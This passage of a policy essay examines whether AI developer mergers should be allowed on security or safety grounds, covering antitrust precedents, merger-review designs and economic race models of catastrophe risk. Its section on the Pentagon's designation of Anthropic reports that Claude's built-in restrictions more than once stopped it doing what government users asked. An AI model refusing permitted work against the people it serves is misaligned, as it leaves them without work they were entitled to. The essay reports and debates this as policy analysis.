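If the two models are about equally good, spies get most of what they want from either one, so the first row matters more and a merger helps. This supports the champion argument, and tighter security at the merged company would strengthen it. For outages, the second row matters more, because the government can keep working when one supplier fails. If two suppliers each have a 10 percent chance of failure and fail independently, the government loses both 1 percent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because developers often share cloud providers and chipmakers.

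There is little direct evidence for either argument in AI. *Antitrust Investigations Have Deep Implications for AI and National Security*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the effects of antitrust action on America's technological edge as highly uncertain. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Antitrust and National Security* warns that remedies can create risks too. For instance, if an authority required a merged developer to license its best model to a competitor, the licence would preserve some competition but also give spies a second copy to steal.

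### United Launch Alliance

The clearest case of a US authority accepting a monopoly for security reasons is the United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture that Boeing and Lockheed Martin announced in May 2005 to combine their launch businesses. They were the only two companies that could put the US government's medium and heavy satellites into orbit. In a letter to the Pentagon, FTC staff warned that the venture would create a monopoly and that the benefits were unlikely to outweigh the harm (Moiseyev 2006, *Proposed Joint Venture Between The Boeing Company and Lockheed Martin Corporation*).

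The Pentagon disagreed. *FTC Approves Creation of United Launch Alliance* reports that it expected fewer failed launches, because a single workforce would launch more often and gain more practice. The FTC's commissioners approved the deal 5–0 in October 2006. They did not try to replace the lost competition, because the Pentagon had concluded that the security benefits exceeded the harm. The FTC's conditions dealt with side issues, such as protecting other satellite and rocket companies' confidential information.

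Kovacic, one of the five commissioners, later reviewed the decision in *Competition Policy Retrospective*. He confirms that the Pentagon's advice was decisive and judges that the FTC made a sound decision. ULA made 140 launches without a failure between its start and July 2020. That is an excellent record, but it doesn't show how much the merger contributed, because nobody knows how the two companies would have done separately. Even a company with a true failure rate of 1 percent would have about a one in four chance of 140 successes in a row.

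Prices are also hard to compare, because the Air Force paid ULA separately to keep its rockets and staff ready. At a Senate hearing in 2014, Musk put the average cost of a ULA launch at about $380 million, while ULA's chief executive put it at $225 million. When the Air Force held a competition for a navigation satellite launch in 2016, SpaceX won with a bid of about $83 million. The Air Force said this was about 40 percent less than it had been paying ULA. ULA, which had not bid, then cut the price of its Atlas V rocket by more than a third.

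SpaceX had not completed a successful launch when the FTC approved ULA, and the agency thought new competitors were unlikely to undo the harm. Kovacic recalls that the Pentagon and NASA gave spoken assurances that they would help new companies qualify, but the FTC did not write them into its order. NASA helped through development funding and contracts, but the Pentagon was slower. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for placing a large order with ULA without competition. SpaceX did not win its first contract of this kind until 2016, nearly ten years after the FTC's vote.

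The case gives some support to both sides. The Pentagon got the reliability it wanted, and the monopoly ended. But the FTC had not expected SpaceX to succeed, so it deserves little credit for the outcome, and taxpayers probably paid too much for years. A merger of AI developers might be harder to undo in the same way. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI developers contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small fraction of what a leading developer spends on computing. Government orders on that scale could not create a new competitor the way NASA's orders did with SpaceX.

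### HPE and Juniper

In ULA's case, the Pentagon was the main customer and gave its advice in a signed letter. Security officials were much less open about their part in Hewlett Packard Enterprise's $14 billion purchase of Juniper Networks, the merger that The Washington Times article defended. The Justice Department sued to stop the deal in January 2025. The two companies were the second and third largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organisations. Together with Cisco, the largest, they had more than 70 percent of the market.

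The Antitrust Division's lawyers wanted HPE to sell Juniper's wireless business. HPE refused, and its executives and lobbyists took the national security argument to intelligence and defense officials. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026) describes this lobbying. In May 2025, an HPE executive and a lobbyist met with the CIA's deputy director and a senior Pentagon official. The lobbyist later spoke to the CIA's director, and HPE also contacted the National Security Agency's chief information officer.

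On 5 June Slater, who led the division, told HPE she did not accept that creating national champions would advance US security. HPE then appealed to the department's leaders, complaining that the division was not taking the security benefits seriously. The order cites press reports that the CIA's director and other intelligence officials expressed support for HPE around this time. The department settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to sell Instant On, a networking business that critics said served mainly small companies, and to license some of Juniper's software. The department later fired two of Slater's deputies, who had objected.

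The Tunney Act, a 1974 law, requires a judge to decide whether such a settlement is in the public interest. Most of these contacts became public because a group of states intervened and obtained documents and testimony. The judge found that HPE should have disclosed its meetings with security officials. HPE had argued that it did not need to disclose them because they were not about the settlement.

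The judge nevertheless approved the deal on 12 August 2026. The government might have lost at trial, because the two companies' market shares were fairly low, and it could have dropped the case if the judge had refused. The California Attorney General's Office complained in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement in Response to Court Approval* that the court approved a "limited" settlement under threat of getting no remedy at all. Lawyers quoted in the Daily Journal's *HPE-Juniper ruling raises questions about future of Tunney Act* (2026) asked whether the law could still control the department's settlements.

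It is unclear how much the security argument affected the result, because HPE's lobbyists also had political connections and the government's case had weaknesses. But no court tested whether the merger would make the country safer. The intelligence officials may have had good reasons to support it, but the public has not seen any, and HPE had privately presented its case to some of those officials beforehand.

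### Security arguments in US antitrust since 1916

O'Keefe, then a policy researcher at OpenAI and an affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, looked for every US antitrust case in which security or foreign policy had a substantial influence. The study's table lists eleven, from German sabotage in the First World War to the Pentagon's failed attempt to gain its own power to review mergers.

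In four of the eleven cases, security and economic considerations supported the same decision. In 1942, for example, the Justice Department forced Standard Oil to end a cartel with the German company I.G. Farben, which had held back American production of synthetic rubber. In the other seven, officials had to choose between the two. They generally favored security in all four of the conflicts O'Keefe dates between 1943 and 1972, although the evidence for one is speculative. They favored economic considerations in two of the three later conflicts.

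The best known of these later conflicts is the breakup of AT&T. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told senators in 1981 that AT&T's telephone network was the military's most important communications link, and urged the Attorney General to drop the case. President Reagan sided with the antitrust lawyers. Presidents took part in five of the seven conflicts, which suggests that a dispute over a merger between two leading AI developers would probably reach the White House.

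O'Keefe attributes the shift partly to the Chicago school's influence on antitrust and partly to the end of the Cold War, and warns that it could reverse. It may already have reversed. The study leaves out ULA, and HPE-Juniper came later. If both count as wins for security, then security has prevailed in three of the five cases since 1980. These numbers are too small to show a trend in either direction. Most of the study's eleven cases also concerned cartels or monopolies rather than mergers, and O'Keefe notes that other cases may have been kept secret.

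More usefully, the study found that by 1994 no court had allowed an otherwise illegal defence merger on the grounds that national security outweighed the harm to competition. The Pentagon's advisers therefore recommended taking such arguments to the antitrust agencies, which can decide not to sue. Judges have been more receptive at other stages of a case. In 2019 an appeals court cited the government's security concerns when it suspended an order the FTC had won against Qualcomm. The next year it overturned the order on ordinary competition grounds.

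O'Keefe found only one case in which the government used antitrust law against a company for an unrelated foreign policy reason. The Eisenhower administration had delayed a suit against the United Fruit Company to protect the company's position in Guatemala. In 1954, after a US-backed coup there, the administration revived the suit, partly to show that it was not serving the company. Companies usually have more reason to expect favours from security officials than punishment. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon shows that punishment is also possible, although the dispute did not involve antitrust law.

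### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models for national security work, but its contracts prohibited their use for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the sequence of events. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept those terms. The company refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude posed a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

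The legal dispute is largely about what counts as a supply chain risk. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines it as the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. Before excluding a supplier, the head of an agency must find that the exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Normally the agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond first.

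On 25 September 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority relied on Anthropic's own account of how it builds restrictions into Claude. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing military operation abroad. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work as needed.

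The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of its decision and then given the company a fair chance to contest it. It also found that the Pentagon had not punished Anthropic for its speech. The Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, the majority found, and not because the company supported AI regulation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

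In August, a federal court in California had reached the opposite conclusion about speech, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for what the company said. That case concerned a parallel designation under a different law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, partly because of this conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports the company's argument that the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. The company also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice the law requires. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening the meaning of supply-chain risk.

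The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to rehear the case, and the September ruling stands in the meantime. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected a rehearing because the court had since 2018 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

The Pentagon has a reasonable point that a military can't depend on a tool that may refuse an order, and that no buyer has to accept a supplier's terms. But the Pentagon could have simply stopped buying Claude. Instead, it used a security power that also stops other contractors from using the model in their work for the Pentagon. Whether or not that was justified, the Pentagon was not a neutral judge, because it was a customer in a dispute with the company it was judging.

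The same conflict of interest would arise if the Pentagon could approve or block mergers of AI developers. Suppose a developer that accepted "any lawful use" wanted to buy one that refused. The Pentagon would have a reason to support the merger even if it left the country with fewer suppliers and no better protection against theft. It could also approve another merger only if the companies dropped their restrictions. Some of those restrictions might be unwise, but others might help keep the models safe.

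The dispute is also the best evidence from AI for the chokepoint argument. The Pentagon could order Claude's removal within 180 days because other American developers sold models it could use. If those developers had merged with Anthropic to form a national champion, officials would have had to accept the company's terms or do without its models.

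## Separate tests applied side by side

A government can keep the competition authority's usual test, have another body assess safety or security, and require a merger to pass both tests. This spares the competition authority from putting a monetary value on a catastrophe and the safety body from estimating what customers would pay. It also limits the damage a biased body can do. If the Pentagon had one of two vetoes, it could still block a merger to protect its interests as a customer, but it could not approve one on its own.

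Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) argues for a similar division of work across AI policy. Under its plan, the FTC and the Justice Department would keep investigating AI deals while developers wrote enforceable safety standards under government supervision. US stockbrokers are already regulated this way, by an industry body that the securities regulator oversees. The commentary does not propose a safety test for mergers.

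### Three ways to combine the tests

The design matters most when the two tests give different results, as they would for two hypothetical mergers. The "safer" merger would cost customers $1 billion a year but make a catastrophe less likely. The "cheaper" merger would save customers the same amount but make a catastrophe more likely.

A legislature could give the competition authority and the safety body separate vetoes. It could instead leave the decision to the competition authority but require it to accept the safety body's advice. Or it could let one body weigh both goals together and accept a loss on one for a larger gain on the other.

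| Design | The safer merger | The cheaper merger |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vetoes | The competition authority blocks it | The safety body blocks it |
| Binding advice | The competition authority blocks it, unless favourable advice also binds | The competition authority must block it |
| Single balance | Passes if the fall in risk is worth more than $1 billion a year | Passes if the rise in risk costs less than $1 billion a year |

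If the safety body's advice binds the competition authority only when it is unfavourable, the results are the same as with separate vetoes, but the companies face one timetable and one appeal. A single decision also makes contradictory conditions less likely, such as one body ordering a merged developer to license its best model to a rival and the other forbidding it. If favourable advice binds too, the safety body can force approval of a merger that harms customers. The FTC came close to treating favourable advice as binding with United Launch Alliance, when it accepted the Pentagon's view of the security benefits although no statute required it to.

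The single balance depends on the same uncheckable estimates as a total welfare sum that includes catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, a change of 0.02 percentage points in its yearly probability is worth $2 billion a year, so the body would approve the safer merger and block the cheaper one. A change of 0.005 points is worth only $500 million a year, so the body would reverse both decisions. With separate vetoes, the safety body needs to know only whether risk would rise by more than an acceptable amount. That is still hard to judge, but officials do not have to compare risk with prices.

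A single balancing test also lets lower prices justify more danger. A legislature can avoid this by letting safety gains justify higher prices but not the reverse. Congress wrote a similar one-way rule for bank mergers.

### Bank mergers in the United States

A US bank needs written approval from a federal regulator before it merges with another. Depending on the merged bank's charter, the regulator is the Comptroller of the Currency, the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). The Bank Merger Act, found in the U.S. Code under *Regulations governing insured depository institutions*, requires the regulator to request a report on competition from the Attorney General, normally due within 30 days.

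The regulator may not approve a bank merger that would create a monopoly. If a merger would substantially lessen competition, the regulator may approve it only if the harm is "clearly outweighed in the public interest" by the benefit to the "convenience and needs" of the community. In every case it must also consider the banks' finances and managers, their record in combating money laundering and, since a 2010 reform, the risk to the stability of the financial system.

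The Attorney General's report does not bind the regulator. But after an approval the banks usually must wait 30 days before merging, and the Justice Department can sue during that time. A suit suspends the approval unless the court orders otherwise. The court reviews the case from scratch, using the same test as the regulator. The regulator can send its own lawyers, so two parts of the federal government may argue against each other. If the department misses the deadline, the merger is safe from most later antitrust challenges.

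A 1964 merger in Nashville shows why a second opinion is useful. Third National Bank, with 33.6 percent of local bank assets, wanted to buy Nashville Bank and Trust, which had 4.8 percent. The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Justice Department all reported that the merger would harm competition. The Comptroller of the Currency approved it anyway, and the Justice Department sued six days later.

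The banks' best argument was that the merger would solve Nashville Bank and Trust's management problem. The bank was profitable, but it had stopped growing, paid low salaries and had no systematic recruiting. Its leaders were also old, with four of its 13 directors 75 or over. A trial judge agreed with the banks, but in 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that courts must first apply the ordinary antitrust test to a bank merger. If the merger fails that test, the banks must prove that its benefits outweigh the harm. These banks also had to show that they had made reasonable efforts to solve the management problem without merging with a major competitor.

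A weaker AI developer could similarly argue that it has too few safety researchers and that the stronger company would supply them. Under the Nashville rule, it would have to show that it had seriously tried to hire more.

A regulator can stop a merger through its other duties even when competition is not the main problem. The Canadian bank TD agreed in February 2022 to buy First Horizon, a Tennessee bank, for $13.4 billion. The banks called off the deal in May 2023 because TD could not say when regulators would approve it. Press reports attributed the delay to concerns about TD's controls on money laundering, and in October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to related charges. No regulator had formally refused the merger, but the delay was enough to end it because banks, unlike most merging companies, cannot merge without a regulator's approval.

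The Act also bars regulators from approving a merger of banks from different states if the combined bank would hold more than 10 percent of US deposits. An exception for failing banks allowed JPMorgan Chase, which was already above the limit, to buy First Republic in 2023. A law for AI developers could set a similar limit on each developer's share of frontier computing capacity. A fixed limit would be easier to apply than an estimate of risk, but the case for an exception would be strong when a developer was about to run out of money.

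### Transfers of nuclear licences

The rules for nuclear plant deals are closer to the design with separate vetoes. The federal rule *Transfer of licenses* (eCFR) prohibits any transfer of control of a reactor licence, even an indirect one, without the written consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Buying a plant's parent company therefore requires consent even if the same subsidiary keeps running the plant. The NRC consents if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful.

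The NRC's *Backgrounder on Reactor License Transfers* explains what "qualified" means in practice. Officials check the new owner's technical expertise, its funds to run and later dismantle the plant, and its insurance. They also ensure that no foreign company controls safety. When a half-British company bought a reactor at Three Mile Island in 1999, the NRC required that the American partner control safety decisions and that US citizens make them. The NRC reviewed more than 115 applications between that sale and January 2020, so companies have plenty of precedents to consult.

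The law does not require the NRC to consider competition once a plant is operating. One example is NextEra's purchase of Dominion, a $66.8 billion merger of two electricity companies announced in May 2026. The NRC is reviewing the indirect transfer of licences for four Dominion plants, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC weighs indirect transfer of licenses in NextEra, Dominion proposed merger* (2026). Connecticut objects that the merger would put all of New England's nuclear power under one owner and end price competition for it. That complaint is outside the NRC's test, but the Justice Department and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can consider it.

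The Justice Department closed its investigation on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Ends Antitrust Review of $66.8 Billion NextEra Deal* (2026) reports that the companies had promised to follow an independent market monitor's recommendations on closing power plants in New England. The department thought this could save customers hundreds of millions of dollars. The NRC can still refuse its consent, and savings for customers would not make up for an unqualified owner.

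The nuclear test has a serious gap as a model for AI because NRC officials ask whether a particular owner can run a particular plant, not whether the country would be safer with more or fewer owners. According to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, reviews deal largely with finances because a transfer usually leaves the plant's staff and procedures unchanged. A merger of two AI developers would probably combine their research teams and change at least one company's safety procedures, so officials would have far more to examine.

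A test of this kind could stop a careless developer from buying a careful one. But like the usual competition test, it would miss most of any danger that came from the number of developers. The legislature would have to make one of the two bodies responsible for assessing that danger.

### What AI developers do not have

Bank and nuclear regulators know the companies they oversee before anyone proposes a merger. Examiners regularly rate each bank, and the NRC keeps inspectors at every operating plant. The companies also hold charters or licences, which give the regulator an opportunity to refuse a merger.

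US developers need no licence to train or sell a frontier model. Around the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up federal reviews of new frontier models, but they are voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). When one developer buys another, a safety body therefore has no licence transfer to block. Congress could solve this part of the problem fairly easily by requiring the companies to send their merger notification to a safety body as well and wait for its consent.

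Settled criteria are harder to create. The NRC can compare a new operator's staff with a published standard for choosing and training nuclear workers. AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks, and experts have no agreed way to rate how safely a developer is run. A safety body that rejected a merger today would have to rely on its general judgement. The companies could not predict its decision, and a court would have little to check that decision against. The body would have nearly as much discretion as a minister applying the public interest standard, though over a narrower subject.

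### Bodies that could take part in late 2026

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers behind it. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the office, has been able to demand information, evaluate these models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers.

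None of these powers covers a change of ownership. The EU Merger Regulation has a competition test, so the Commission could not prohibit a merger just because the AI Office thought it dangerous, though it could act against the merged company's models later. The office's knowledge of both developers would be the closest AI equivalent of a bank examiner's file, and EU legislators could require merger officials to take the office's advice. But an AI Office veto would not be fully independent of the merger decision, because the same commissioners would be responsible for both.

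The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical staff to advise on a merger, but it tests models by agreement with developers and cannot force them to hand one over. Parliament would have to pass a law to give it a veto over mergers.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also relies on developers' cooperation. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks and license independent organisations to check them, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that an earlier draft would have had CAISI certify these organisations.

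The *FRONTIER Act* is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, says the bill would require only very large developers to have a licensed organisation judge whether their safety practices were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. BillTrack50 notes that the bill would override state laws that add new duties on auditing and incident reporting, which would make it harder for a state such as California to build up similar expertise.

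The bill would license inspectors, so its licences would not give the government control over who owns a developer. But the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules, including one on what counts as a material change to a safety framework. A merger would almost certainly cause such a change. Congress could require an inspector to approve the combined framework before the companies merged, which would create something close to the NRC's consent. If the bill became law in January 2027, the rules would be due in July, and the new officials would have no experience applying them.

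*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that outside experts test them for four kinds of risk, including biological weapons and loss of control. The government could then block a model that failed. The criteria would be useful, but they would apply to models rather than owners. A merger can make two developers less careful in future without changing any model they have already built.

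A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would set a higher bar. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) calls the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Whatever its merits for models, that threshold would make a merger veto almost useless, because a merger is far more likely to raise a risk gradually than to create an imminent one.

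For now, then, these bodies could only advise a competition authority, or a minister using investment screening powers.

### Blocked deals, rescues and delay

Two vetoes mean more mistaken refusals. If each body wrongly blocks one good merger in 20, and their mistakes are independent, together they block nearly one in ten. The companies get no extra protection against mistaken approvals, because the two bodies look for different things. Supporters can reply that a mistaken refusal is easier to correct, since companies can change their plans and apply again, while a completed merger is hard to undo.

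The objection about rescue is stronger. With separate vetoes, the safer merger fails even if it would greatly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the competition authority cannot take that into account. This would be a large loss if rivalry between developers turned out to be a main source of danger. One advantage of the strict rule is that companies gain nothing by exaggerating safety benefits to the competition authority. But the Bank Merger Act's narrow exception, which companies must prove they qualify for, is a reasonable compromise. A ministerial override could serve the same purpose but would be more exposed to lobbying. Few AI mergers could meet the bank standard on today's evidence, and the Nashville rule would exclude benefits that the developers could get without merging.

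Cost and delay are the most practical objections. To merge, NextEra and Dominion need the consent of three states, FERC and the NRC as well as antitrust clearance, according to the Center for American Progress. The Justice Department finished its antitrust review six months after the companies announced the merger, but state hearings were still going on (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ closes NextEra-Dominion antitrust probe as state hearings continue*). The companies expect to close by late 2027 (Penrod, 2026, *NextEra on track to close Dominion merger by late 2027, executives say*). If an AI developer had to wait 18 months, many of its researchers might leave, and the models officials had examined would be out of date.

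Bankers have complained for years about facing separate merger tests. The Congressional Research Service records that in September 2024 the Comptroller and the FDIC changed how they evaluate mergers and the Justice Department replaced its bank guidelines, but the Federal Reserve kept its approach. The policy a bank faced therefore depended partly on its charter. One trade group, quoted in Banking Dive, complained that the changes were "further muddying the waters". The Comptroller and the FDIC reversed their changes the next year.

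In 2026, lawmakers and regulators pushed for faster bank merger reviews. House Republicans asked the Fed to clear long-delayed applications (Law360, *House Republicans Urge Fed To Speed Up Bank M&A Reviews*), and the FDIC proposed new timelines in September (Sanneh, 2026, *FDIC proposes faster merger reviews, preemption for state banks*). A House committee also approved a bill that would drop the required Justice Department report if the merged bank had less than $10 billion in assets (American Action Forum, *The Bank Competition Modernization Act*).

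An AI law could avoid much of the delay by applying only to the few largest developers and having both reviews run at the same time. The NRC, for example, approved the licence transfer for Vistra's purchase of another nuclear operator while FERC was still considering the deal, according to World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves transfer of licences*. The AI law could also give both reviewers the same deadline.

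The law would have to say what happens if the safety body misses its deadline. If the merger is approved by default, an understaffed office could let through a dangerous deal. If it is blocked by default, officials could stop a merger by doing nothing, without giving reasons that anyone could challenge. For the few mergers this large, consent should probably remain necessary, but the companies should be able to ask a court to order a reasoned decision once the deadline has passed.

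## Whether fewer frontier developers would mean less risk of catastrophe

A safety body with a veto, or a minister weighing safety against prices, would have to judge whether a merger makes a catastrophe more or less likely. Economists have mostly studied this with models of a race, in which developers give up some safety to finish sooner. In most of these models, having fewer developers lowers the risk. Evidence from industries where people can count the failures is mixed.

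### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if the AI fails, there is a disaster. The losers' precautions don't affect that probability.

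The parameter μ measures how much capability matters relative to risk-taking. If μ is 10, differences in capability usually decide the race, but if it is 0.5, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

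Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking the win from a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains ε × se/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

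se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en)

This holds when μ is less than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses complete safety. More rivals make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own lack of precautions, while the gain from overtaking stays the same.

Teams that know their own capability x, but not their rivals', choose s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1, up to a maximum of 1. The overall risk is then

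1 − nμ/((n + 1)k) if μ < k, or kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) if μ ≥ k

If every capability is public, only the leader's margin over the second team, Δ, matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e (again up to 1), which is just fast enough that the second team would not gain by trying to overtake. The risk is

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e, with (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) added if μ ≥ e

With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

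| Teams | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Going from five teams to four lowers the risk by 6 to 10 percentage points, and going from three to two lowers it by 11 to 33. Teams' knowledge of each other's capabilities raises the risk, because a team that sees a rival close behind has more reason to cut corners. Lower enmity also reduces the risk substantially. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams without this knowledge run a 20 percent risk, which is lower than the risk for three teams at full enmity.

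The rule that more teams mean more risk has an exception. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams but 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

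The model represents a merger very crudely, as the removal of one team, and the merged team is no more capable than any other. In the model, a team with no rivals would also choose complete safety, because the only drawback of precautions is a higher chance of losing the race. A real monopolist would lose revenue by waiting, so the safety of a monopoly is close to being an assumption of the model.

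### Models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) represents a merger more realistically by keeping the industry's total resources fixed. Companies divide these resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total, they put more of it into speed overall, and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Once the number of companies passes a threshold, they race even though they expect the resulting AI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would harm them anyway.

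The critical number also determines whether extra computing capacity is dangerous. Extra capacity always brings powerful AI sooner, but when there are few companies it can lower the risk of catastrophe, because they spend part of it on safety. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that governments could limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The paper claims only that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

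Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts numbers on the race. Each developer divides its computing between customers, capability research and safety research. A catastrophe caused by one developer destroys the value of all of them. Delay helps because safety knowledge builds up before the models reach their most dangerous stage. A developer accepts one more month of delay only if that reduces the cumulative hazard, the monthly risks added together, by at least

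Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves a developer's odds of winning the market, and π is the prize for winning, as a share of the industry's value. The term Nr grows with N because each developer counts only its own share of the danger. The rest of the formula is the gain from taking the prize away from rivals. With Gan's figures, the formula gives 8.3 percent for three developers but only r, or 0.25 percent, for a single developer.

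| Racing developers | Computing spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These probabilities are illustrations, not predictions. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets κ so that three developers choose to spend half their computing power on capability. The way risk changes with the number of developers is more useful than the risk levels themselves. In the model, a merger from five developers to four doesn't change the risk, because developers race as fast as they can in either case, while a merger from three to two lowers it by 22 percentage points.

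The result also depends on whether extra time makes AI safer. If safety research achieved nothing, a slower race would only keep people exposed to dangerous models for longer, and developers in Gan's model would have no reason to slow down. Gan also assumes that each developer's computing power stays the same however many developers there are. If merging companies combined their chips, they could use a smaller share of them for capability and still advance as fast as before.

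Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find a smaller advantage for monopoly. In their model, two companies advance their technology until they decide to stop, then keep earning from what they have built. The danger rises as the leading technology advances. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, they go at least as far as a monopolist would, but no further than the point where neither would gain by pulling ahead of a rival that had stopped. In several cases the paper works out, these two limits are close together, so replacing two rivals with one company would change little.

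*Racing to Ruin* also differs from Armstrong and colleagues' model on the effect of information. Teams in the older model choose their safety level once, so news of a close rival can only push them to take more risk. In *Racing to Ruin*, a company that stops knows its rival will see this and can stop too. If the news travels slowly enough, it is possible that neither ever stops, which makes disaster certain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the same two economists, adds that a long delay between building a model and releasing it lets a company gain a larger secret lead. Better information about what the remaining developers are doing might therefore help more than a merger.

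All these models treat developers as identical or nearly so, as does *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which two symmetric players learn to make AI safe at the same fixed rate. Real mergers often leave one strong company and some weaker ones, and an experiment suggests that this imbalance matters. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between safe development, which moves them one step forward each round, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5 steps and pays more right away. The race lasts at least five rounds, and each later round has a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player in front wins 100 units of experimental money but may suffer a setback.

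The experiment's main result is that falling behind leads players to choose unsafe development. If people at AI companies behave the same way, a merger of the two leaders could make the remaining developers more reckless, even though it would remove a competitor. But the setback in the game hurts only the winner, so the experiment does not show how people would act if they could cause a disaster for everyone.

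### How much of the harm a merged developer would count

Vipra and Korinek argue that developers in a concentrated market may take into account safety risks they would otherwise ignore. They would have less reason to skimp on safety research, and governments would have fewer companies to monitor. A monopolist also tends to charge more and sell less, which reduces any harm that grows with use.

Suppose five developers are worth $1 trillion each, and a catastrophe would destroy all of them and cost the world $10 trillion in total. One developer can save money by cutting its testing, which would raise the yearly probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. This would add $1 billion a year to the world's expected losses, but the developer counts only the expected loss of its own $1 trillion.

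| Company deciding whether to cut testing | Expected loss it counts |
|---|---|
| One of five developers | $100 million |
| Two developers after a merger | $200 million |
| All five as a monopoly | $500 million |

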